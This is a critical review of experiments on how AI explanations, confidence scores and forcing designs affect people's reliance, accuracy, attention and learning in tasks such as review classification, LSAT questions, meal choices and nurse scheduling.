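Of the 90 people who mentioned the confidence score, 27% said they were likely to distrust the AI when the score fell below a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. One wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." People mentioned the score equally often whether or not they had seen explanations, and the researchers concluded that confidence was the main information people used.

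Among people who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. About 17% used highlights to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 2% for the LSAT arguments, perhaps because checking an argument takes more work than glancing at a highlighted word. These figures come from participants' own accounts, which may miss influences they did not notice.

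Participants were also more likely to rate the AI's help useful when it gave expert adaptive explanations than when it showed only a confidence score. The shares were 70% and 57% for beer reviews, 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for LSAT questions. A developer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the explanations worked, even though they had not significantly improved accuracy.

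### Revealing the answer before the reasons

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares an AI's answer alone with the same answer plus reasons, a comparison that was missing in 2021. In its first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the answer of a specialised puzzle-solving model.

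| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy but barely changed their confidence. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy. Among 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, participants were right 33.7% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0% after the explanation, a net loss of three correct answers.

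The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit. The staged procedure may also have reduced the explanation's effect, since participants had already chosen an answer twice before they saw it.

Two larger experiments showed each participant a single version of the screen, with 20 people per condition and an AI that was right on six of ten problems. In one, which used similar visual puzzles, people working alone scored 24.6% and those with an AI scored 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences between the kinds of help. The other used LSAT questions with answers and explanations from ChatGPT-5, and reused the expert arguments from 2021. The table shows the LSAT results and two of the puzzle conditions.

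| Task and help | Agreed when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, language model's reasons | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, answer probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, expert reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, language model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

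On the puzzles, people who saw a language model's reasons followed more right answers than people who saw probabilities, which raised their overall accuracy by 5.0 points, but they recovered from fewer wrong answers, which lowered it by 8.5. Neither measure differed significantly across the conditions. The comparison between reasons and probabilities is also weak because the two groups received answers from different models, on puzzles selected separately for each condition.

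The language model's reasons worked much better on the LSAT questions. Compared with the AI's answer alone, they led people to accept right answers more often, which added 16 points to overall accuracy, and to recover from wrong ones more often, which added 8. Persuasion alone therefore cannot account for the result. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Probabilities did not help on the LSAT questions. They were ChatGPT-5's own confidence ratings for each answer, and they were often very high when the answer was wrong. Participants in the 2021 study saw corrected scores, on cases chosen so that the scores varied widely. A confidence score is a strong alternative to explanations only if it is lower when the AI is wrong.

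The LSAT result does not isolate the effect of the amount of explanation. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four answers, whereas the expert texts argued for an answer. People who read the model's reasons may have done better because they could compare the options, because the writing was better or because it gave more detail. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it cannot strictly establish complementary performance, although their 72.5% accuracy was well above the AI's 60% and the 48.5% achieved by people who saw only its answer.

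### Were the explanations good enough?

One objection to the 2021 result is that highlighted words are poor explanations, because they show which words influenced a classification but not how the words fit together. For example, a reader needs the whole phrase "I expected to hate this" to interpret the word "hate."

Bansal and colleagues anticipated this objection and included the expert reasons to address it, but their reply has limits. The expert reasons for the reviews were phrases that one researcher had chosen for being convincing, and those for the LSAT questions included persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Such explanations may be better at winning agreement than at exposing mistakes, and the researchers themselves suggest that convincingness may be the wrong aim. They had hoped that the AI's highlights would look odd when it was wrong, but an informal check showed that the highlights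 usually still looked plausible.

Two of the researchers later made a more general argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. For instance, people can check a factual answer against a highlighted passage from a trusted source, but a highlighted adjective doesn't show whether a review is positive overall. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the team did not achieve complementary performance, and in three, including both kinds of task from 2021, it achieved it both with and without explanations. The remaining five are the only ones whose explanations they classify as allowing verification. This is suggestive, but they classified the explanations after the results were published. They also classify the 2021 LSAT arguments as not allowing verification,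 so the success of ChatGPT-5's reasons implies that checkability depends on the explanation's text as well as the task.

Another possibility is that highlights mostly repeat what people have already noticed. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) at Northwestern University describes a method that instead highlights information that adds to what the person already uses.

### Effort, speed and learning

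Crowd workers have an incentive to hurry, so they may not have considered the explanations carefully. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by screening participants, excluding the fastest and paying for accuracy. On the review tasks, each correct answer earned 5 cents, with an extra 50 cents for exceeding 90% or a dollar for exceeding 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so copying it could not earn either bonus. The LSAT incentives were weaker, because copying the AI's 65% was enough to pass the 50% bonus threshold, but teams that beat the AI cannot have merely copied it. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to experts making high-stakes decisions.

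Evidence on whether explanations help experts is mixed, so expertise alone does not seem to make explanations useful. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), domain experts did real work tasks with an AI that either gave no explanation or showed heatmaps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heatmaps. But Berger, Analytis and colleagues report in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) that explanations did not improve dermatologists' diagnoses of skin cancer beyond what the AI's advice had already achieved.

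The 2021 study measured success by accuracy, so it could have missed other benefits, such as highlights letting people read reviews faster at the same accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine speed, although participants reported that it improved. They also note a conflict between speed and independent thought. Their screen showed the AI's answer before people had formed their own, which saves time but risks anchoring people on the AI's view.

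The experiment also leaves open whether explanations taught participants anything about the task, because it did not test them later without the AI. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), a dissertation that includes the experiment, mentions that participants who worked on reviews learned after each case whether they had been right, so they could learn when to trust the AI.

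### Complementary performance as a goal

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) write in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that the ideal outcome is for a team to outperform both the person and the AI working alone, but that researchers have rarely observed this. The partners must make different mistakes, even if they are equally accurate. Suppose people score 82% on beer reviews and the AI 84%. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 97% of reviews, so choosing well between them could raise accuracy well above 84%. If people fail on every review that the AI fails on, even perfect choices cannot beat 84%.

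A team can also use these differences without any explanations. Berger and colleagues reanalysed data from several experiments, including the 2021 review tasks, to test a simple procedure. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The procedure was more accurate than giving one person AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three were in the hotel-review task, where people working alone did little better than chance.

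The procedure uses more labour, since it needed a second person for 22% of book reviews and up to 49% of cases in other tasks. It also catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. Across ten datasets without explanations, it was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people given the AI's advice when the AI was wrong, and 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It could therefore be the worse choice for someone who mainly wants to catch the AI's errors.

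## Nutrition decisions: do people think about the explanation?

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) examined whether people think about an AI's explanations by testing what they had learned from them. Learning while doing something else, such as making a decision, is called *incidental learning*.

### Three questions about each fact

Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, for example that soy beans contain more protein than most other beans. Participants answered three questions on each of eight facts, in a mixed order. The first question on a fact measured what they already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third measured what they had learned.

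Two kinds of help involved no AI and appeared in all three experiments. With minimal feedback, people answered and then saw "Correct" or "Not quite". With explanation feedback, they also saw a sentence such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat." The remaining kind was a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, which worked differently in each experiment:

- In Experiment 1, it showed a recommended meal and a one-sentence explanation along with the question.
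- In Experiment 2, people answered alone, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer.
- In Experiment 3, it showed the explanation but no recommendation.

Each participant used all three kinds of help, with different facts for each. The researchers told them that the Meal Assistant was usually but not always right, although it never made a mistake.

Gajos and Mamykina report accuracy as *normalized change*, the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. Someone who goes from 50% correct on the first questions to 75% on later ones has achieved half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5. For someone who gets worse, normalized change is the loss divided by the starting accuracy. The averages below are therefore not percentages of correct answers.

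| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI showed | Recommendation and explanation | The same, after a first answer | Explanation only |
| Participants | 251 | 268 | 221 |
| **Improvement while help was available** | | | |
| Minimal feedback | 0.167 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Explanation feedback | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.144 |
| AI | 0.341 | 0.391 | 0.422 |
| **Improvement afterwards (learning)** | | | |
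| Minimal feedback | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| Explanation feedback | 0.325 | 0.354 | 0.320 |
| AI | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.342 |

All three AI designs helped people with the immediate decision. But when the AI gave a recommendation, people learned no more than they did from minimal feedback, even if they had answered before seeing it. When the AI gave only the explanation, they learned significantly more than from minimal feedback and about as much as from explanation feedback.

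The first experiment also compares the same sentence in two settings. The learning score was 0.325 when people saw the sentence as feedback on an answer, but only 0.206 when they saw it next to a recommendation (p = 0.018). People could learn from the sentence, so its content doesn't explain why they learned so little from it next to a recommendation. But the feedback also had the advantage of telling people whether they had been right, and Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback, or to information they attribute to human experts.

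No experiment compared two AI designs directly. A rough calculation from the published test statistics puts the AI's advantage over minimal feedback in Experiment 3 about two standard errors above that in Experiment 1, and about three above that in Experiment 2. The participants differed too, since most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid crowd workers. That is unlikely to explain the result, because Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with volunteers only and reached the same conclusions. (They give the size of this replication as 270 in one place and 300 in another.)

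### Why leaving out the recommendation could help

Someone who sees "choose meal A" can act without reading further, while someone who sees only that avocados are high in fat has to find the avocado and work out which meal that fact supports. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation aids. In one earlier study, people using a map that showed their location found their way equally well with or without turn arrows, but they learned more about the area without them. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) similarly argues that withholding a recommendation forces people to consider the options. It adds that such designs still explain only the machine's own choice and don't help people weigh the alternatives.

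The screens also differed in their green arrows, which pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design and to the recommended answer in the other AI designs. People may have learned more from the explanation-only design because its arrows drew their attention to the text. Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge this but think the effect was very small, because people also learned from explanation feedback, which had no arrows. Their argument is reasonable, but moving the arrows in a further experiment would have settled the question.

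The learning test was also easy in some respects. The explanation stated the exact fact that the third question tested, and the median participant finished the whole study in six minutes. Remembering a sentence for a few minutes takes some attention, but much less than evaluating an argument. Because the AI was always right, the experiments cannot show whether people would have noticed a bad explanation. People who process a false explanation more thoroughly may just learn something false.

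Participants chose between only two meals, so one relevant fact was enough to identify the answer. A doctor choosing among many treatments would need to know why one is better than the particular alternative they have in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) presents a method that predicts a person's likely answer and explains why the AI's choice is better. As the title indicates, this can improve people's own skills, so hiding the recommendation may not be the only way to help them learn.

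Help from an AI may also replace practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the AI was no longer available. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may be due to differences between the people who asked and those who didn't.

### Making people wait, ask or decide first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person stops to think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether such steps would reduce overreliance on AI.

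The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient and its replacement from lists of about ten options each. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by showing how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how closely its flavour matched the original ingredient's. On a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

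Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, either alone or with a message about the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs made people click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own decision before seeing the same suggestion and explanation. Each participant used two designs, for 12 scored meals each, and the researchers pooled the results by category.

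| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by 16 points (p = 0.003), but people with no AI were still much better at finding the right ingredient on the meals the AI got wrong. For the complete replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

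Overall accuracy did not improve either. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the main source of carbohydrates about 72% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately and 67% with the forcing designs. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss offset most of the gain from cases where it was wrong. Both groups' overall accuracy was well below the AI's 75%.

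These figures suggest that people got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, since the gap between how often they accepted each grew from about 8 points to 19. But they may not have read the explanations more carefully. On these meals the AI had missed an ingredient that people could see in the photograph, so relying more on their own eyes would have had the same effect. Gajos and Mamykina later proposed a similar explanation for the design in which people decide first, after finding that it produced no learning. They suggested that it may reduce overreliance by making people consider what they already know, without making them combine that knowledge with the AI's explanation.

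### Lower ratings and uneven benefits

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design reduces overreliance and how much people like it, but the direct comparisons support this only weakly. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.91 when people saw the explanation immediately and 3.72 with the forcing designs, and willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant, though people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64).

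The stronger evidence is correlational. People who did better when the AI was wrong also trusted and liked the system less. The forcing designs may have caused both the better performance and the lower ratings, but noticing that an AI keeps missing the rice is a good reason to trust it less under any design.

The researchers also divided participants by *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of best replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition (p = 0.002). Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing may widen the gap between these groups.

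On the simpler task of finding the main source of carbohydrates, however, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The evidence for unequal benefits therefore depends on the harder measure, on which the low group may have struggled because it lacked nutritional knowledge. The high group rated the forcing designs about 0.3 points lower on both trust and preference, while the low group's ratings did not change significantly. Gajos and Mamykina found a similar gap in how much people learned from explanations without recommendations, with average scores of 0.388 in the high group and 0.255 in the low group (p = 0.02).

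Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among people low in need for cognition. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a debiasing exercise on physicians without any AI. The physicians believed it worked, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

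### Six kinds of support for diabetes meals

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested a wider range of designs in *Engaging with AI*. Their 108 participants chose which of two meals would better control the blood sugar of someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, they first chose alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Finally, they saw the suggestion with one of six kinds of support and could change their answer again. The researchers randomly assigned 18 people to each kind of support.

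The table gives the paper's engagement figures for the second and third phases and average trust before and after the experiment, on a seven-point scale.

| Support | Engagement figure, phase 2 | Engagement figure, phase 3 | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text explanation | 0.139 | 0.067 | 5.17 | 4.89 |
| Picture with foods labelled | 0.100 | 0.108 | 5.33 | 5.06 |
| Confidence levels for the AI and the user | 0.183 | 0.033 | 5.22 | 5.00 |
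| User enters both confidence levels | 0.072 | 0.006 | 4.61 | 4.28 |
| AI asks questions about the meals | 0.092 | 0.044 | 5.67 | 5.28 |
| Chart of past correct and wrong answers | 0.456 | 0.394 | 5.06 | 4.28 |

Chen and colleagues report that engagement rose significantly with four designs: the text, the displayed confidence levels, the confidence levels that users entered, and the chart. But with all four, the engagement figure fell between the second phase and the third. They give no formula for these figures but call them "changes" from the first phase, so they may reflect how often people changed their answers. If so, a fall could simply mean that people had made up their minds after seeing the suggestion. The figures are therefore not good evidence that any design made people think harder.

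Average trust fell in all six groups, but the fall was significant only with the chart, although the paper's text attributes the significant fall to the AI's questions. People rated the AI as significantly more reliable after using text explanations or labelled pictures. Both before-and-after comparisons are weak because the first questionnaire asked about AI systems in general and the second asked about the one in the study.

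The abstract and the detailed results also conflict on task performance. According to the abstract, text explanations, confidence levels and the chart significantly improved accuracy. In the detailed results, labelled pictures (p = 0.018) and confidence levels (p = 0.004) did so, while the chart fell short of significance (p = 0.092). Only the confidence levels were significant in both accounts, and they could have given people a hint about the answer. To estimate the user's confidence, the researchers gave a language model the correct answer to the current question and asked how likely the user was to choose it.

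Random assignment would allow a comparison between the six designs, but Chen and colleagues compare the groups only on questionnaire ratings. They test engagement and accuracy between phases within each group. No group had a third look at the meals without extra support, so any improvement could have come from the additional time. With 18 people per group, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

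The AI was right on 77.5% of the choices. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched to its answer 42% of the time if it was right and 46% of the time if it was wrong. So people showed no ability to tell good advice from bad when deciding whether to switch, and their accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 67.5%.

### Delivery and amount

Two of these studies kept the explanation the same and changed how people received it. People learned more when the sentence about avocados came as feedback instead of next to a recommendation, and they overrelied on the AI less when they had to wait, click or decide before seeing its suggestion. The only information added in the 2021 experiment, the message about the AI's confidence, made no significant difference, but the experiment had only about 44 people per design and could easily have missed an effect.

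Chen and colleagues tried to measure the amount of information directly by calculating an "information load" for each kind of support from the number of items or length of text. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with load. The confidence levels and the chart had the same low load of 0.602, but only the confidence levels clearly improved accuracy. The AI's questions had the highest load, 1.965, and did not clearly improve accuracy.

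Delivery therefore matters, but none of these experiments shows that it matters more than detail, because none varied the length of an explanation while keeping its delivery the same. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) came closer to doing this. In two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. All received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. The researchers expected the partial explanation to make people think. It did reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, but the full explanation reduced it more.

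This result does not necessarily conflict with what Gajos and Mamykina found. They removed the AI's conclusion but kept the information people needed to reach it themselves. A partial explanation keeps the conclusion and removes some of the information people could use to check it.

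## Reading times, eye tracking and detail revealed in steps

Gajos and Mamykina judged how much people had thought about an explanation by what they learned from it. Reading times and eye movements measure attention more directly but more crudely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations. They turned to reading times after finding that many participants had spent little time on any of the explanations.

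### Glancing at the reasons

Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they read a table of grades, credits, family background and finances, made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. The analysis covers 283 people recruited online. Of these, 72 saw no explanation. The others saw how much each fact had counted towards the AI's prediction, as coloured highlights in the table (74 people), a bar chart (63) or text (74).

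The median final decision took 5.9 seconds, including decisions by people who had no explanation to read. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation. Among people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. Some may have read it and been unwilling to give an answer they knew was wrong, but most had probably not read that far. They had little reason to, because the instruction came with the easiest student in the set, for whom everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed.

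The hurried participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on first choices to 72.3% on final ones, just below the AI's 73%, so they were not simply careless. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. The slow decisions probably included more of the students who were hard to judge, so this gap doesn't show that reading lowers accuracy.

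Disagreement was one of the best predictors of attention. When the AI agreed with people's first choice, they took only 54% as long over the final one as when it disagreed. Explanation type also mattered:

| Explanation | Time on final choice, relative to no explanation | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, relative to no explanation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (0.6 to 3.4) |
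| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times (2.0 to 21.7) |

The times in the second column are hard to interpret as time spent thinking because, as Spillner and colleagues acknowledge, a paragraph takes longer to read than a highlight. The last column covers only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first choice. People switched in 42.9% of those cases. They were less likely to switch if they had spent longer on their first choice, but time spent on the final choice had no significant effect. People switched more with the slower formats, but there is little sign that careful reading was the cause.

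The odds ratios also look larger than the changes in probability they describe. Odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. Multiplying them by 6.5 raises the model's baseline chance of switching from about 36% to 79%, roughly doubling it. That estimate is for people without prior experience of AI. For people with experience, the same model implies that text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

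The text did little to help newcomers tell good suggestions from bad. Those who read it switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with AI experience switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, so they were better at telling the two apart but rejected many more right answers. Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences between these subgroups statistically.

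The whole analysis was exploratory, since the researchers chose their questions after seeing the data, and the results need confirmation in a new sample. People who saw highlights or no explanation were also in a first round with scripted AI suggestions, while people who saw text or bar charts were in a second round with a working model of the same accuracy. Differences in the participants or the suggestions, rather than the format, could therefore explain some of the extra switching.

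If people do read explanations mainly when the AI disagrees with them, they save time but take some risk. They almost never abandoned a choice the AI had confirmed (0.68% of cases), so an explanation would rarely have changed the outcome in those cases. But when the person and the AI make the same mistake, skipping the explanation may mean missing the only warning.

### Looking at the advice and at the schedule

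The researchers in the house-price experiments suspected that visible weights drew attention away from the apartment, but they did not use eye tracking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers who regularly plan shifts.

Each participant wore eye-tracking glasses and reviewed six suggested changes to a ward's schedule with explanations and six without, in varying order. A typical suggestion was to give a nurse a day off instead of an early shift. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants could accept or decline each change.

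| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Time on the advice (mean) | 28 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Time on the schedule (mean) | 124 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, on a seven-point scale (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

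Both shifts in the share of viewing time were statistically significant (p = 0.037 for the advice and 0.020 for the schedule) and large, with effect sizes of 0.68 and −0.78 on a scale where 1 or −1 would mean that every participant changed in the same direction. Acceptance and confidence did not change significantly. But with 16 people, a comparison of this kind reliably detects only effects of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate change in acceptance.

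Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations "substituted for" checking. They suggest that people took the reason as reassurance and spent less time on the schedule, where they could have tested it. That is possible, but the gaze data don't establish it. The area counted as "advice" included the explanation, so anyone who read the extra words spent more time there. The significant results are for shares of a total, so the schedule's share would fall even if people studied it for as long as before.

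The researchers did not find a reliable change in the seconds spent on any area of the screen, and times varied widely between people. The averages do look as if reading the explanations replaced some time on the schedule, since people spent about 162 seconds in total on the advice, the schedule and a list of rule violations in both versions. But three participants missed the explanations entirely, so this could not have happened for them. Less time on the schedule also need not mean less checking. A planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" knows to look at that day's staffing total, and may verify the suggestion faster than one who first has to work out its purpose.

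The researchers did not score the quality of the suggestions people accepted, so we don't know whether they accepted more bad advice. A better test would include harmful changes with plausible reasons, plus a version that replaces each reason with an equally long but uninformative sentence. If people accepted the harmful changes more often with either text than with none, the reassurance account would look much stronger.

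Eleven participants found the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said they were more willing to act on the advice, yet the average number of suggestions accepted rose by only 0.06. One participant, who said "Less is more," preferred the version without explanations.

The same participants also worked with staffing forecasts, with and without a shaded band that showed uncertainty. Their average confidence was 5.00 without the band and 3.94 with it (p = 0.006). Lower confidence can be the right response to an uncertain forecast, but many participants had misread the band. They looked for its peak instead of its width, even after reading a note on how to interpret it.

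### Soundness and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes an explanation's *soundness*, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, from its *completeness*, which is how much of the system it describes. Using a simplified stand-in for the real model reduces soundness, while leaving out a step reduces completeness. For example, "reduction of overstaffing" may be a true reason for a change, but it leaves out nearly everything about how the scheduling system selected that change.

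Their system recommended music. From about 200,000 users of the site Last.fm, it found the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's and chose artists those users often played. It then predicted which of those artists' songs the participant would like, using 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommendations while consulting explanations on paper. Five were in the medium group described below, and four were in each of the other three groups.

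| Soundness / completeness | Why the system chose the song | Similar listeners shown | System's certainty | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | Four of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium / medium | One tree that approximated all 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High / low | Four of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low / high | A tree with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

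After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the system had recommended it. Kulesza and colleagues used the answers and a final questionnaire to score each person's *mental model*, or understanding of how the system worked. They subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to strike the best balance. The group with high soundness but low completeness also did badly. People who saw the four trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more details about twice as often as the others (7.0 versus 3.3 times per person).

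The scoring accounts for some of this pattern. Participants lost a point for saying that the system followed a single path through one decision tree, even though the medium and low-soundness groups' sheets showed a single tree. The penalty is fair, since the sheets were misleading, but it makes the medium group's poor result less surprising. Only the two high-completeness groups received the overview of the process, so they also had more correct statements to repeat.

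To measure willingness to attend, the researchers asked people whether learning about the recommender was worth the time and whether they would spend as long learning about other recommenders, then subtracted ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. Both high-completeness groups gave more favourable answers than the other two. The low-soundness, high-completeness group's answers were the most favourable, with an average more than three times that of the medium group or the high-soundness, low-completeness group.

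That group also trusted its explanations least. One member could not understand why the system "keeps going back to" loudness and never used energy or anything else. The single-feature tree was easy to read but visibly too simple. The group with the soundest and most complete explanations gave most of the highest trust ratings.

These results are better treated as hypotheses than as estimates. Each comparison rests on eight or nine people, and the researchers report no significance tests between the groups. A researcher also sat with each participant and kept asking for reasons, so participants had to pay more attention than most people give a music app. Completeness also combined the amount of information with its type. Showing 15 similar listeners instead of five gives more of the same information, while the overview adds a different kind. The overview may have been the useful part, since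 half of the participants who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet.

Other evidence suggests that longer explanations have drawbacks. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations led to slower responses and lower satisfaction.

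People are also poor judges of what an explanation leaves out. Every participant in the music study at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested telling people what an explanation did not cover. When the explanation showed how much each input had mattered, people who were told this rated it as less detailed, although it contained as much as before. Ratings were higher when the system also supplied some of the missing information. A rating of "sufficiently detailed" may therefore mean only that the reader hasn't noticed a gap.

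### A little first, more on request

In *progressive disclosure*, a system first shows a little and reveals more when the user asks, so it can offer a full explanation without making everyone read it. Software designers have long used it to keep advanced controls out of beginners' way. Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed it for AI explanations in *Progressive Disclosure*, after two studies of a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was.

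In the first study, 74 people wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience, once with each version of the program. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating. The other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. After watching a demonstration, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate (4.57 compared with 4.24). After using both, 37 people chose each version as the one they would use again, and trust in the two did not differ significantly.

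Thirteen people called the coloured words distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Others noticed mistakes, such as the program marking "isolated" as unimportant when it was one participant's most negative word. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge believed it took the whole context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same model, which only added up weights for individual words.

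Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simple feedback at first, partly because it hides potential errors. Hiding errors might make a program more pleasant to use, but it's a poor aim if people need to know when to rely on the answer. Their model explained only about a quarter of the variation in people's moods, so users who lost confidence in it after seeing its word weights had come to a more accurate view of it.

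Some apparent errors, however, were reasonable. In the second study, which used think-aloud interviews with 12 students, several objected that the program treated "I" as slightly negative. Earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" to low mood, but the screen didn't show this research. Some students wanted to see only the most important words. Another clicked the button that revealed the word colours, then tried to click it again, hoping for further explanation.

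In response to these reactions, Springer and Whittaker proposed a button that would show a one-sentence explanation on the first click, then the most influential words, then the remaining words and finally details of the model. They did not test this full sequence. In the second study, half of the students saw the word colours as they wrote and half saw them only on request afterwards, but the researchers interviewed the students about their reactions and did not compare the two groups' performance.

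Other researchers make similar recommendations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) notes that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence, and recommends layers that users can expand. Rollwagen and colleagues favour a brief, prominent reason with more available on demand. In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) built three such layers into a system that recommends tweets, from highlighted keywords to the steps of the algorithm. How their 31 participants reacted to each level depended on the purpose of the explanation and the participant's characteristics, so no single level suited everyone.

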